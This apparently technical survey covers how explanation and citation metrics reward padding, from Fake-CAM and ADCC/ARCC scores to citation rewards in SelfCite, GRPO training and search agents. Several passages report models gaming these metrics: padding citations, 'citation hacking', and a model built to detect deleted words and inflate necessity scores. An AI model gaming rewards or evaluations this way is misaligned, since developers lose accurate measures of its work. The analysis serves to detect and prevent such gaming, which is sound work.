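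**Set size and the number of wrong items are different measures.** With one right label, the average set size equals the average number of false labels plus the coverage, so two methods with equal coverage rank the same way on either measure, as Vovk and colleagues prove. This no longer holds when there are several supporting passages. If one system cites two good sources and another cites a good source and an irrelevant one, their citations have the same size and recall, but only the second system has cited an irrelevant source. Evaluators should report the number of irrelevant passages alongside total length, which is still needed to detect duplicates.

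**The most relevant passages may not form the best set**, because several can support the same part of a statement. This differs from choosing labels, where Mortier and colleagues show that the best set of *k* is always the *k* most probable ones. In the earlier cycling example, two passages about heart health might rank above the only passage about cholesterol. Citing the top two would leave half of the statement unsupported, while citing one of each kind would support all of it. A system that chooses passages as a group can therefore reach the same recall with fewer citations.

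**The guarantee is an average.** A system could support 98% of easy statements and only 58% of hard ones, and still reach 90% overall if four fifths of the statements are easy. An evaluator should therefore report recall separately for important groups, such as statements that need several sources. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

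The calibration statements must also resemble the new ones. Several statements from one answer tend to share the same search results and errors, so an evaluator should sample one statement per answer or calibrate on whole answers. A new model or search engine requires a new calibration. If an entailment model supplied the labels, the guarantee covers only support as defined by that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

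### Limiting irrelevant citations instead

An evaluator can also cap the average number of irrelevant citations and compare recall. Conformal risk control, an extension of the same method, allows this because lowering the threshold never reduces the number of irrelevant citations. Suppose the limit is an average of one irrelevant citation per statement, and no statement can have more than ten. With 99 calibration statements, the evaluator adds up their irrelevant citations, adds ten for the worst possible new statement, and divides by 100. The result must be at most one, so the evaluator picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration statements have no more than 90 irrelevant citations in total.

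A system can meet the limit by citing nothing, just as it can meet a coverage requirement by citing everything, so systems have to be compared on recall. This version suits settings where a misleading source does more harm than a missing one. Fixed recall suits settings where every statement needs evidence that the reader can check.

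## Scoring highlights on model inputs

An evaluator can check a citation by reading it, but has to rerun the model to check a highlight, first on the highlighted part alone (sufficiency) and then on the rest of the input (necessity). A highlight that covers the whole input does well on both tests, so a highlight metric has to account for size separately.

### Sufficiency and necessity scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the usual scores for text in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that justify each label. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for input x. If r is the highlighted part and x∖r is the rest, the scores are:

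- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r). This is the score described earlier, and lower is better.
- Necessity = m(x) − m(x∖r). Higher is better, because removing the highlight should reduce the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues call this score comprehensiveness.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review "Great film with fine acting" is positive, and 50% confident when it receives no text. With invented but plausible values for the partial highlights, the scores are:

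| Highlight | Confidence from highlight alone | Confidence from the rest | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "great", "fine" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Whole review | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

The whole review scores best in both columns. A partial highlight can score higher on necessity or sufficiency only when the words outside it lower the model's confidence in its prediction. For example, removing "superb" from "dull plot, superb acting" leaves "dull", which might push the model's confidence below 50%.

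Combining the two scores doesn't help, because the whole input scores well on both. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) covers models that classify graphs, such as molecules, and takes the harmonic mean of the share of explanations that are sufficient and the share that are necessary. The whole graph is always sufficient. If the model puts an empty graph in one fixed class, the whole graph is also necessary for every prediction of another class, because removing it changes the prediction. Highlighting everything would then score 0.67 with two equally common classes and 0.91 with six.

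A stricter definition of sufficiency never favours a smaller highlight over the whole input either. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that the whole input always passes a sufficiency test based on deleting other parts of the same input. They also study a stricter definition, under which a highlight is sufficient only if every input containing it has the same label. Even the whole input can fail this test. The one-word review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative. When the whole input fails, every smaller highlight in it fails too, because any input that contains the whole input also contains the highlight. In nine of the ten datasets they examined, at least some inputs had no sufficient highlight under this definition.

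A size limit has to be combined with both the sufficiency and necessity tests. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a highlighter that marks only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one. A second model trained on these highlights can learn the code and predict every label correctly, so the highlights are sufficient and very short, but they explain nothing. They fail the necessity test because the words that reveal the label remain in the rest of the text.

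### Comparing highlights of the same size

The simplest way to control for size is to make every method highlight the same amount. Many methods give each word an importance score, so an evaluator can select the highest-scoring words up to a fixed number. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. They also calculate both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

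Their averages for movie reviews show what a method gains over a random ranking:

| Ranking method | Necessity (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME estimates each word's importance by changing the input and observing the output. The other two methods use the model's gradients and its attention weights. A system that gave every word the same importance would rank the words in random order, so it should score about the same as the random ranking.

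Attention-based highlights score higher than gradient-based ones on sufficiency but lower on necessity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank the same pair of highlights in opposite orders, even when the highlights are equally long. Suppose a model predicts an infection if a patient's notes mention both fever and cough, or both rash and swelling, and these notes mention all four. Highlighting "fever" and "cough" is sufficient, because those two words alone produce the prediction, but not necessary, because the other pair remains when they are removed. Highlighting "fever" and "rash" is necessary, because removing them breaks up both pairs, but not sufficient, because they don't form a complete pair. An evaluator should therefore report both scores, or explain why one matters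 more for the intended use.

Researchers still match sizes in this way. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages scores over highlights covering 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text to control for highlight length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods that highlight single words with methods that highlight longer spans. Because spans usually contain more words, it gives every method the same word count on each input. It also includes a baseline of randomly chosen words, matched to the average count.

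A random baseline is especially useful if the evaluator matches its length to each highlight. A system that highlights the whole input then has a gain over chance of exactly zero, because a random highlight of that length is also the whole input. The same comparison works for systems that choose their own highlight length.

Averaging over sizes scores a ranking of words, which may differ from the highlight that users see. A system could rank words well and then display all of them, so the evaluator should also report the size of the displayed highlight. The sizes are also percentages, which cover very different amounts of text in different datasets. The top 5% is less than one token in an ERASER dataset that averages 16 tokens per input, and about 240 tokens in another that averages 4,761.

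Matching sizes and averaging don't protect against a model built to pass the tests. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a model can detect missing words and respond differently. On movie reviews, this raised the necessity score of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 while leaving the predictions and highlights on ordinary inputs essentially unchanged. The scores are therefore safer for comparing highlights on one fixed model than for comparing models.

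The same problem arises for circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's performance when the other components are disabled, so the whole network is trivially faithful. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, therefore scores each method over a range of circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used this benchmark and measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Researchers who control for size must still choose how to disable components, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in method often led to very different scores.

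### Fake-CAM and the ADCC score

Image classifiers show most clearly that a metric can reward highlighting everything. Class activation mapping (CAM) is a family of methods for showing which parts of an image led to a prediction. A convolutional network's activation maps are coarse grids that record where the network responded to particular patterns. A CAM method takes a weighted sum of these maps and enlarges it to the size of the image, giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

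A common sufficiency score for these maps is the average drop. The evaluator multiplies each pixel by its value in the map, so pixels with a map value of 0 turn black, and runs the classifier on the masked image. If y is the classifier's confidence on the original image and o is its confidence on the masked one, the drop is 100 × max(0, y − o)/y. The evaluator averages the drop over many images, and a lower average is better.

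Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested this score in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. It gives every pixel a value of 1 except the top-left one, which gets 0. They ran it on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The table compares Fake-CAM with three of the five real methods they tested on a network called VGG-16.

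| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
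| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |

Fake-CAM has an average drop of 0.15, compared with 26.13 for Score-CAM, the best real method on this network. It also scores better on a related measure, the share of images for which masking raises the classifier's confidence, at 45.51% compared with 24.75% for Score-CAM.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a replacement called ADCC, which combines the average drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is high when the map highlights most of the image. Coherency measures whether the method produces a similar map when it runs again on the masked image. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1, ADCC is their harmonic mean, after subtracting complexity and drop from 1:

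ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop))

The complexity term gives Fake-CAM its low ADCC score. Fake-CAM's map turns off only one of the image's 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so 1 − complexity is 1/50,176. ADCC is then about three times that, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01 in the table. The coherency term doesn't penalize Fake-CAM, because Fake-CAM produces the same map whatever the image.

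The deletion score had already ranked Fake-CAM last on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. To compute this score, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the classifier's confidence curve. A good map makes the confidence fall quickly. Fake-CAM gives almost every pixel the same importance, so it gives no useful order for removing them.

The insertion score, which adds pixels in order of importance, was less reliable. It ranked Fake-CAM last on five networks but ahead of three of the five real methods on VGG-16. Pham (2023) writes in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* that Poppi and colleagues showed that all of these measures are easy to manipulate, but their results do not support this for the deletion score.

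### HalfCAM and the ARCC score

ADCC penalizes a map that highlights everything at full strength, but a map can also highlight everything at half strength. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) tests this with HalfCAM, which gives every pixel a value of 0.5 except one set to 0 and one set to 1. Multiplying an image by this map darkens it but hides almost nothing, so the classifier can often still recognize the image.

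Suppose that HalfCAM has a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a drop of 0.1. Its ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73, which is above Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16 and close to Grad-CAM++'s 0.76. An even darker map could score higher. If the classifier recognized the image as well at a quarter of its brightness as at full brightness, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 1.33 + 1), or 0.90.

Domeniconi and colleagues ran HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks and found that it scored comparably to real methods on average drop and ADCC. Researchers still use ADCC to compare maps, as in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025).

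The replacement that Domeniconi and colleagues propose, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but swaps the average drop for a ranking test called ROAD:

1. Remove the most important 20% of pixels and record the classifier's confidence. Fill the gaps by blending them with their surroundings, so that the edges of the removed area don't distort the result.
2. Do the same with the least important 20%.
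3. Subtract the confidence in step 1 from the confidence in step 2.
4. Repeat with 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, and average the four differences.

A good map has a high score because removing important pixels does much more damage than removing unimportant ones. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so both removal orders are arbitrary and the difference should be close to zero. If HalfCAM's ROAD score were 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or 0.06. In the experiment, HalfCAM and the other trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

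If the ROAD score is negative, an implementation of ARCC should set both it and the total to zero. ROAD is negative when a map ranks pixels worse than chance, and the harmonic mean isn't meaningful with a negative input. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.5, the formula gives 3, although the highest legitimate score is 1.

ROAD also needs the complexity term, because it depends only on the ranking of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues took a Grad-CAM++ map and raised every value to the power of 1/8. This turns 0.1 into 0.75, so the map highlights much more of the image, but the ranking stays the same. ROAD remained at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

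To check whether ARCC identifies good maps, Domeniconi and colleagues created images for which the right answer was known. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for all six kinds of shape, so they gave no clue to the label. The networks identified about 99% of the shapes correctly, which suggests that they used the pixels of the shape. The researchers then produced maps with ten methods and measured how closely each map matched the shape. ARCC correlated with this match more strongly than any other metric did.

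In the same comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. ARCC's advantage over ROAD may therefore depend on the images. The shape dataset deliberately includes very small objects, which favours a metric that penalizes large highlights. The true answer is also an assumption, since a network might recognize a triangle from one corner.

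ARCC also gives lower scores to correct maps of large objects. Suppose two perfect maps each have a coherency of 1 and a ROAD score of 0.9, but one object fills 10% of its image and the other fills 60%. The first map's ARCC is 0.93 and the second's is 0.65. Evaluators should therefore compare methods on the same images and not treat the score as an absolute measure of quality.

### Finding minimal sets by deletion

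Another way to control for size is to require a sufficient highlight and then make it as small as possible. An evaluator can start with the whole input and remove one piece at a time, putting a piece back only if removing it changes the output. The search ends when removing any remaining piece would change the output.

Suppose that a model calls a review positive if it contains "superb", or if it contains both "well" and "acted". For the review "Superb film, well acted", deletion from left to right gives:

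| Word tested | Words left without it | Still positive? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | film, well, acted | Yes | Remove |
| "film" | well, acted | Yes | Remove |
| "well" | acted | No | Keep |
| "acted" | well | No | Keep |

The result, "well acted", is a minimal sufficient set but not the smallest one, since "superb" is enough on its own. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a similar example from formal logic, in which {C} and {E, G} are both minimal explanations but only {C} is smallest.

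The result depends on the order of deletion. Here, the search finds "superb" unless it tests that word before both "well" and "acted". A random order therefore finds the smallest set two times out of three, and three independent random orders all miss it only 1 time in 27. Running the search several times and keeping the smallest result improves the odds with little extra computation, but it does not guarantee finding the smallest set on longer inputs.

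*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. It uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. The method tries to remove large groups first and tests smaller groups only when that fails. In the paper's example, a prediction depends on units 2 and 4 out of eight. The method discards units 5 to 8 together, then removes 1 and 3 separately. This takes 11 tests, more than the eight needed to test each unit once, but removing large groups saves time when there are many units and few are needed.

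Khadka and colleagues guarantee only that no single unit can be removed from the final set while preserving the prediction, because finding the smallest set is computationally intractable in general. This guarantee is slightly weaker than minimality, since removing two units together might still preserve the prediction.

They also use a faster version, which tests each unit once, for networks in which units contribute independently. They state that it gives the same guarantee, but this can fail when some units count against the prediction. Suppose three units contribute +2, +2 and −3, and the prediction holds while the total is above zero. If the method tests the positive units first, it keeps both, because removing either would make the total −1. It then removes the negative unit, which raises the total to 4. Either positive unit could now be removed, but the method doesn't test them again.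 Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this.

The size of a minimal set also depends on what counts as the same output. DD-CAM requires only that the most likely class stays the same, so the model's confidence may fall considerably. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that about 46% of language models' written reasoning could be removed if only the final answer had to stay the same, 39% if the model's probabilities also had to stay close to the original, and 34% under a tighter limit.

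Deletion can even leave an empty highlight. If a classifier labels a blank scan "no tumour", an empty highlight is sufficient for every scan with that label. Weinbauer and colleagues prove this more generally for classes whose members stay in the class whatever is deleted, such as graphs without loops, since deleting parts of a graph never creates a loop. These predictions depend on the absence of something, so a highlight may be the wrong kind of explanation for them.

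On 2,000 ImageNet images and eight networks, DD-CAM had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons with seven other CAM methods. Its lead in ADCC was small on convolutional networks. On those whose units contribute independently, it scored 0.809, against 0.801 for the next best method. On vision transformers, Score-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.810 against DD-CAM's 0.799.

A minimal set of units can still produce a large highlight, because each unit in a convolutional network is an activation map that can cover much of the image. On the networks with interacting units, Layer-CAM, which does not search for a minimal set, had a lower complexity than DD-CAM (0.19 against 0.22). An evaluator should therefore measure the area of the displayed highlight as well as the number of units behind it.

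Khadka and colleagues also compared highlights with boxes that radiologists had drawn around disease on 1,000 chest X-rays. DD-CAM had a precision of 0.307 and a recall of 0.692, compared with 0.251 and 0.568 for the strongest alternative, Recipro-CAM. On average, more than two thirds of the area DD-CAM highlighted was outside the radiologists' boxes. Some of that area may have influenced the model, since the boxes show where the disease is and not what the model used.

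## Using a grounding metric as a training reward

A metric that doesn't penalise padding does limited harm when it is used only to report results, because the systems under test usually weren't built to exploit it. It can do more harm as a training reward, because the model writes many answers and learns to favour those that score higher, even when they do so only because they cite more.

Even a tiny flaw in the metric can have a large effect on training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model generates a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four answers score 0.80 and four others score 0.81 because of extra citations. The average is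 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the answers with extra citations have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 0.30 instead of 0.01.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train a model on yes/no legal questions with a deliberately flawed reward, which favored citations, legal jargon and length but ignored correctness. Citations rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell mainly because answers grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which cut off the final line containing the yes or no. The share of answers in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's test answers passed a check for plausible form, so such a check would not have revealed the problem.

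### SelfCite's reward

No serious developer would pay for citations by the piece without checking them, but more careful rewards can also favour padding. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as the reward, which avoids the need for human labels. For a statement *r*, cited sentences *E* and full context *C*, the reward is:

log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

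The reward adds a sufficiency score, log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*), to a necessity score, log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*). The two full-context terms cancel, which leaves log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*).

If the model cites the whole context, *E* equals *C* and the reward becomes log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | no context). The formula contains no penalty for size. In the running example, two of the ten passages support each statement and either is enough alone. Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −2 when the model sees at least one supporting passage and −10 when it sees none. These values are invented, but they show how the reward behaves:

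| Passages cited | Log-probability from cited text | Log-probability from the rest | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both supporting | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| All ten | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| One irrelevant | −10 | −2 | −8 |

Citing only one of the two supporting passages earns no reward, because the other remains in the context. Citing both earns 8, and adding the eight irrelevant passages does not lower the reward. If only one passage supported the statement, citing it alone would earn the same reward as citing everything.

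Selective citation can still score higher than citing the whole context when surplus text distracts the model. A set *E* beats the whole context *C* if log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*) is greater than log p(*r* | *C* without *E*) − log p(*r* | no context). Removing the uncited text must therefore raise the log-probability of *r* by more than that text would raise it on its own. This gives some protection against padding, but less as models get better at ignoring irrelevant text.

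### Choosing among sampled citations

Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without any training. For each statement, they sampled ten sets of citations from the model, about five of them distinct on average, and kept the set with the highest reward. They excluded sets that cited more than 384 tokens in total, unless the cited text was a single sentence.

The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but the citation lengths are averages over all five datasets in the LongBench-Cite benchmark.

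| Selection rule | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest citation | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| SelfCite reward, 256-token cap | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| SelfCite reward, 384-token cap | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| SelfCite reward, no cap | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Picking the longest citation, regardless of its content, raised F1 by a point because recall rose more than precision fell. A developer who watched only F1 would have counted this as an improvement, even though citations became 67% longer.

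SelfCite's reward did much better, raising both recall and precision. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged the citations, so the improvement is not just a higher score on the reward itself. With the 256-token cap, citations were almost as short as without selection, and F1 still rose by 2.3 points, about half of the 4.7-point gain seen with longer citations. Removing the cap made citations 31% longer than with the 384-token cap and slightly lowered F1.

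### Length balancing

Sampling ten sets of citations for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used SimPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both answers in a pair made the same statements, but the rejected one had the model's original citations and the preferred one had the citations that the reward selected.

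The selected citations were slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues made the preferred and rejected answers cite the same number of sentences. If the rejected answer cited fewer, they added citations to random nearby sentences, and if it cited more, they removed some at random. For example, if the preferred answer cites sentences 302, 303 and 306 and the rejected one cites only 303, they might add citations to sentences 297 and 310.

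The next table again shows scores on HotpotQA. The lengths appear to be averages over all five datasets, as before.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, no balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 1,000 examples, balanced | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 examples, balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
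| 4,000 examples, balanced | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 examples, balanced | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Without balancing, training amplified a small bias toward longer citations. Selection alone made citations 12% longer, but training on the selected citations made them 83% longer and pushed F1 below its starting point. Balancing prevented most of this.

Balancing removes length as a clue in the training pairs, but it doesn't limit how much the trained model cites. Citations kept getting longer as the number of examples increased. With 8,000 examples, they were more than twice their original length and F1 was back near its starting value. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model drifted away from the answers in its training data because SimPO does not keep it close to its original behaviour. They then ran three shorter rounds of training, each with 2,000 new examples from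 the latest version of the model. Performance improved in every round, most in the first.

Citation length was an earlier warning sign than F1. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 examples lowered F1 by only 1.2 points but made citations 27% longer, so a developer should track both when deciding when to stop training.

### Rewards per citation and rewards based on ratios

SelfCite scores all of a statement's citations together. Another approach is to reward each citation separately and add up the results. An early example is Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. Their reward has three parts:

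- +0.2 for each key fact that the answer includes, and −0.2 for each one it misses
- +0.2 for each sentence that its citations fully support, and −0.2 for each other sentence
- +0.2 for each citation that passes the ALCE precision rule, and −0.2 for each one that fails

The reward penalizes irrelevant citations, but it also gives credit for every duplicate citation that supports the sentence on its own. The table shows the citation part of the reward for one supported statement, alongside the F1 for the same citations.

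| Citations | Summed reward | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting passage | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Two supporting passages | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Two supporting and eight irrelevant passages | −1.0 | 0.33 |
| Twenty supporting passages | 4.2 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues retrieved only five passages per question, so duplicates could raise a sentence's reward to 1.2 at most. An agent that reads dozens of web pages could collect many more duplicates.

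A summed reward also encourages uncertain citations. If a correct citation adds *a* to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts *b*, another citation raises the reward on average when its chance of being correct exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, that threshold is 50%. A model whose extra citations are correct 60% of the time gains an average of 0.04 from each one, however many it has already made. Precision is a ratio, so these extra citations would lower it on average if it were already above 60%. F1 behaves in a way that is between the two, for the reasons given earlier.

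Making the penalty four times the bonus would raise the threshold to 80%, but duplicate citations would still increase the reward. Setting the bonus for individual citations to zero would fix that. The model would still have a reason to cite, because it would earn 0.2 for each supported sentence, and it would still lose 0.2 for each irrelevant citation. Long or repeated citations would then carry no penalty, so the reward would also need a penalty for the amount of text cited.

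Rewarding citations separately lets the model learn which ones were good. Huang and colleagues placed each citation's reward on its closing bracket and compared this with giving the model the same total reward at the end of the answer. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, reinforcement learning gave a citation precision of 51.1% with separate rewards and 49.3% with a single total. A developer could keep this benefit without rewarding the model for citing more by dividing each citation's reward by the number of citations in the answer.

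Huang and colleagues got their best results by first fine-tuning the model on answers built from its highest-scoring sampled sentences, and then using reinforcement learning with separate rewards. Together, the two steps raised precision on ELI5 from 45.7% to 60.2%. Irrelevant citations still made up about 32% of the citation errors in 30 of this model's answers that the researchers inspected. In one case, the model answered a question about quantum spin from memory and cited two documents that did not contain the answer.

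### Search and research agents

Agents that search the web over many steps have more opportunity to pad, since they can cite every page they opened. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained such agents on questions that combine several separate facts. Their citation reward is the share of these facts that meet three conditions:

1. The answer names the people, places or things involved.
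2. The cited pages, taken together, support the fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

The citation reward used by Zhang, Lv and colleagues is a ratio with the number of facts in the question, not the number of citations, as its denominator. It therefore works like recall, and citing more pages should never lower it. To stop agents from exploiting this, they count at most 20 cited pages. They also give the citation reward only to correct answers, where it makes up 30% of the total reward.

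The table compares agents on a set of test questions that all three answered correctly. These questions combined about ten facts each on average.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| With the citation reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The citation reward increased the number of cited pages by 13% and the number of supported and connected facts by 16%. This looks like better evidence rather than padding, and the agents stayed far below the 20-page limit. However, the figures do not measure how many of the cited pages were relevant.

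The third condition also mattered. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues removed it, agents learned to earn the reward with things that fitted individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. The smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a difficult web search benchmark, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved document to maximize coverage. To guard against this, their judge gives each answer a coverage score and a separate penalty for irrelevant citations. The method rescales each score within a group of answers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies coverage by 3, correctness by 2 and the irrelevance penalty by −1, and adds the results.

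The rescaling can let a tiny gain in coverage outweigh the penalty. Suppose half the answers in a group cite extra documents and are otherwise the same as the rest. If the extra documents raise coverage from 0.80 to 0.81, the padded answers score +1 on both coverage and irrelevance, for a weighted total of 3 − 1 = +2, and the others score −2. If the extra documents don't change coverage, it adds nothing to the total and the padded answers score −1, so the penalty works. Real groups vary in other ways too, which would weaken this effect. A developer could avoid the problem by combining the raw scores before rescaling the total.

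*DR Tulu* updates its reward during training. A language model compares several of the agent's answers to the same question and writes new scoring criteria, including negative ones for undesirable habits. A negative criterion can, for example, discourage the agent from copying retrieved text word for word, a habit that raises citation precision without real synthesis. This method can respond to tricks that the developer did not foresee. But it discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same, so it could miss padding once every answer is padded. A fixed limit on cited text would still apply then.

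The strictest remedy is to allow only one citation. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), an agent reads a passage with a missing citation from a scholarly paper and must choose one retrieved paper to fill the gap. The reward depends only on whether it chose the paper that the original author cited. This suits tasks with one expected answer, but not statements that need several sources.

### Whether a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

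Penalizing length may cause a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward can lead the model to exploit another. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted an amount proportional to each answer's length from its reward. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

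| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty was the cause. A likely explanation is that short answers leave less room to express doubt.

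The results of Huang and colleagues show a related trade-off for citations, which Lamparth and colleagues did not study. Huang and colleagues trained a model on QAMPARI, a set of questions with many correct answers. Its recall of correct answers was 12.6% with only the two citation rewards and 17.5% with the correctness reward included. With the correctness reward alone, recall rose to 23.1%, but citation precision fell from 21.7% to 16.7%.

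SelfCite did not have this problem. Average answer correctness across the five datasets was 69.6 before preference training and 69.8 after. One reason may be that the preferred and rejected answers contained identical statements, so the training did little to reward changes to the statements.

A penalty on cited text could lead the model to leave difficult statements uncited, make vaguer statements that are easier to support, or copy its sources. A developer should therefore track the share of statements without citations, the number of statements, the overlap with source wording, and the correctness of the answers.

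These measurements have to come from answers the model produces under the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of existing answers cannot show whether a fix removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Training changes which answers the model writes, and the fixed set may not contain the new kind. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

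A developer can do a first check of a reward without a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues suggest selecting the best of several sampled answers under the new reward, or running a short round of reinforcement learning, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. For a citation reward, the developer can compare the citations in the selected answers with those from the longest-citation baseline that Chuang and colleagues used. If they are much the same, the reward is mostly measuring length.

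The developer should make this comparison separately for each question. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models, which score answers during training. Across all answers, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias.

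## Checking the metric against what readers prefer

Asking people to compare two answers, one of them padded with unnecessary citations, may reveal over-citation that a metric misses, but only if people dislike the padding. If they like it, their votes will favour the padded answer, and a model trained on those votes will learn to pad. The evidence so far is mixed. General users favoured answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones, while researchers were more selective.

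### Votes from general users and researchers

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could ask two anonymous AI models with web search the same question and vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from users in 136 countries.

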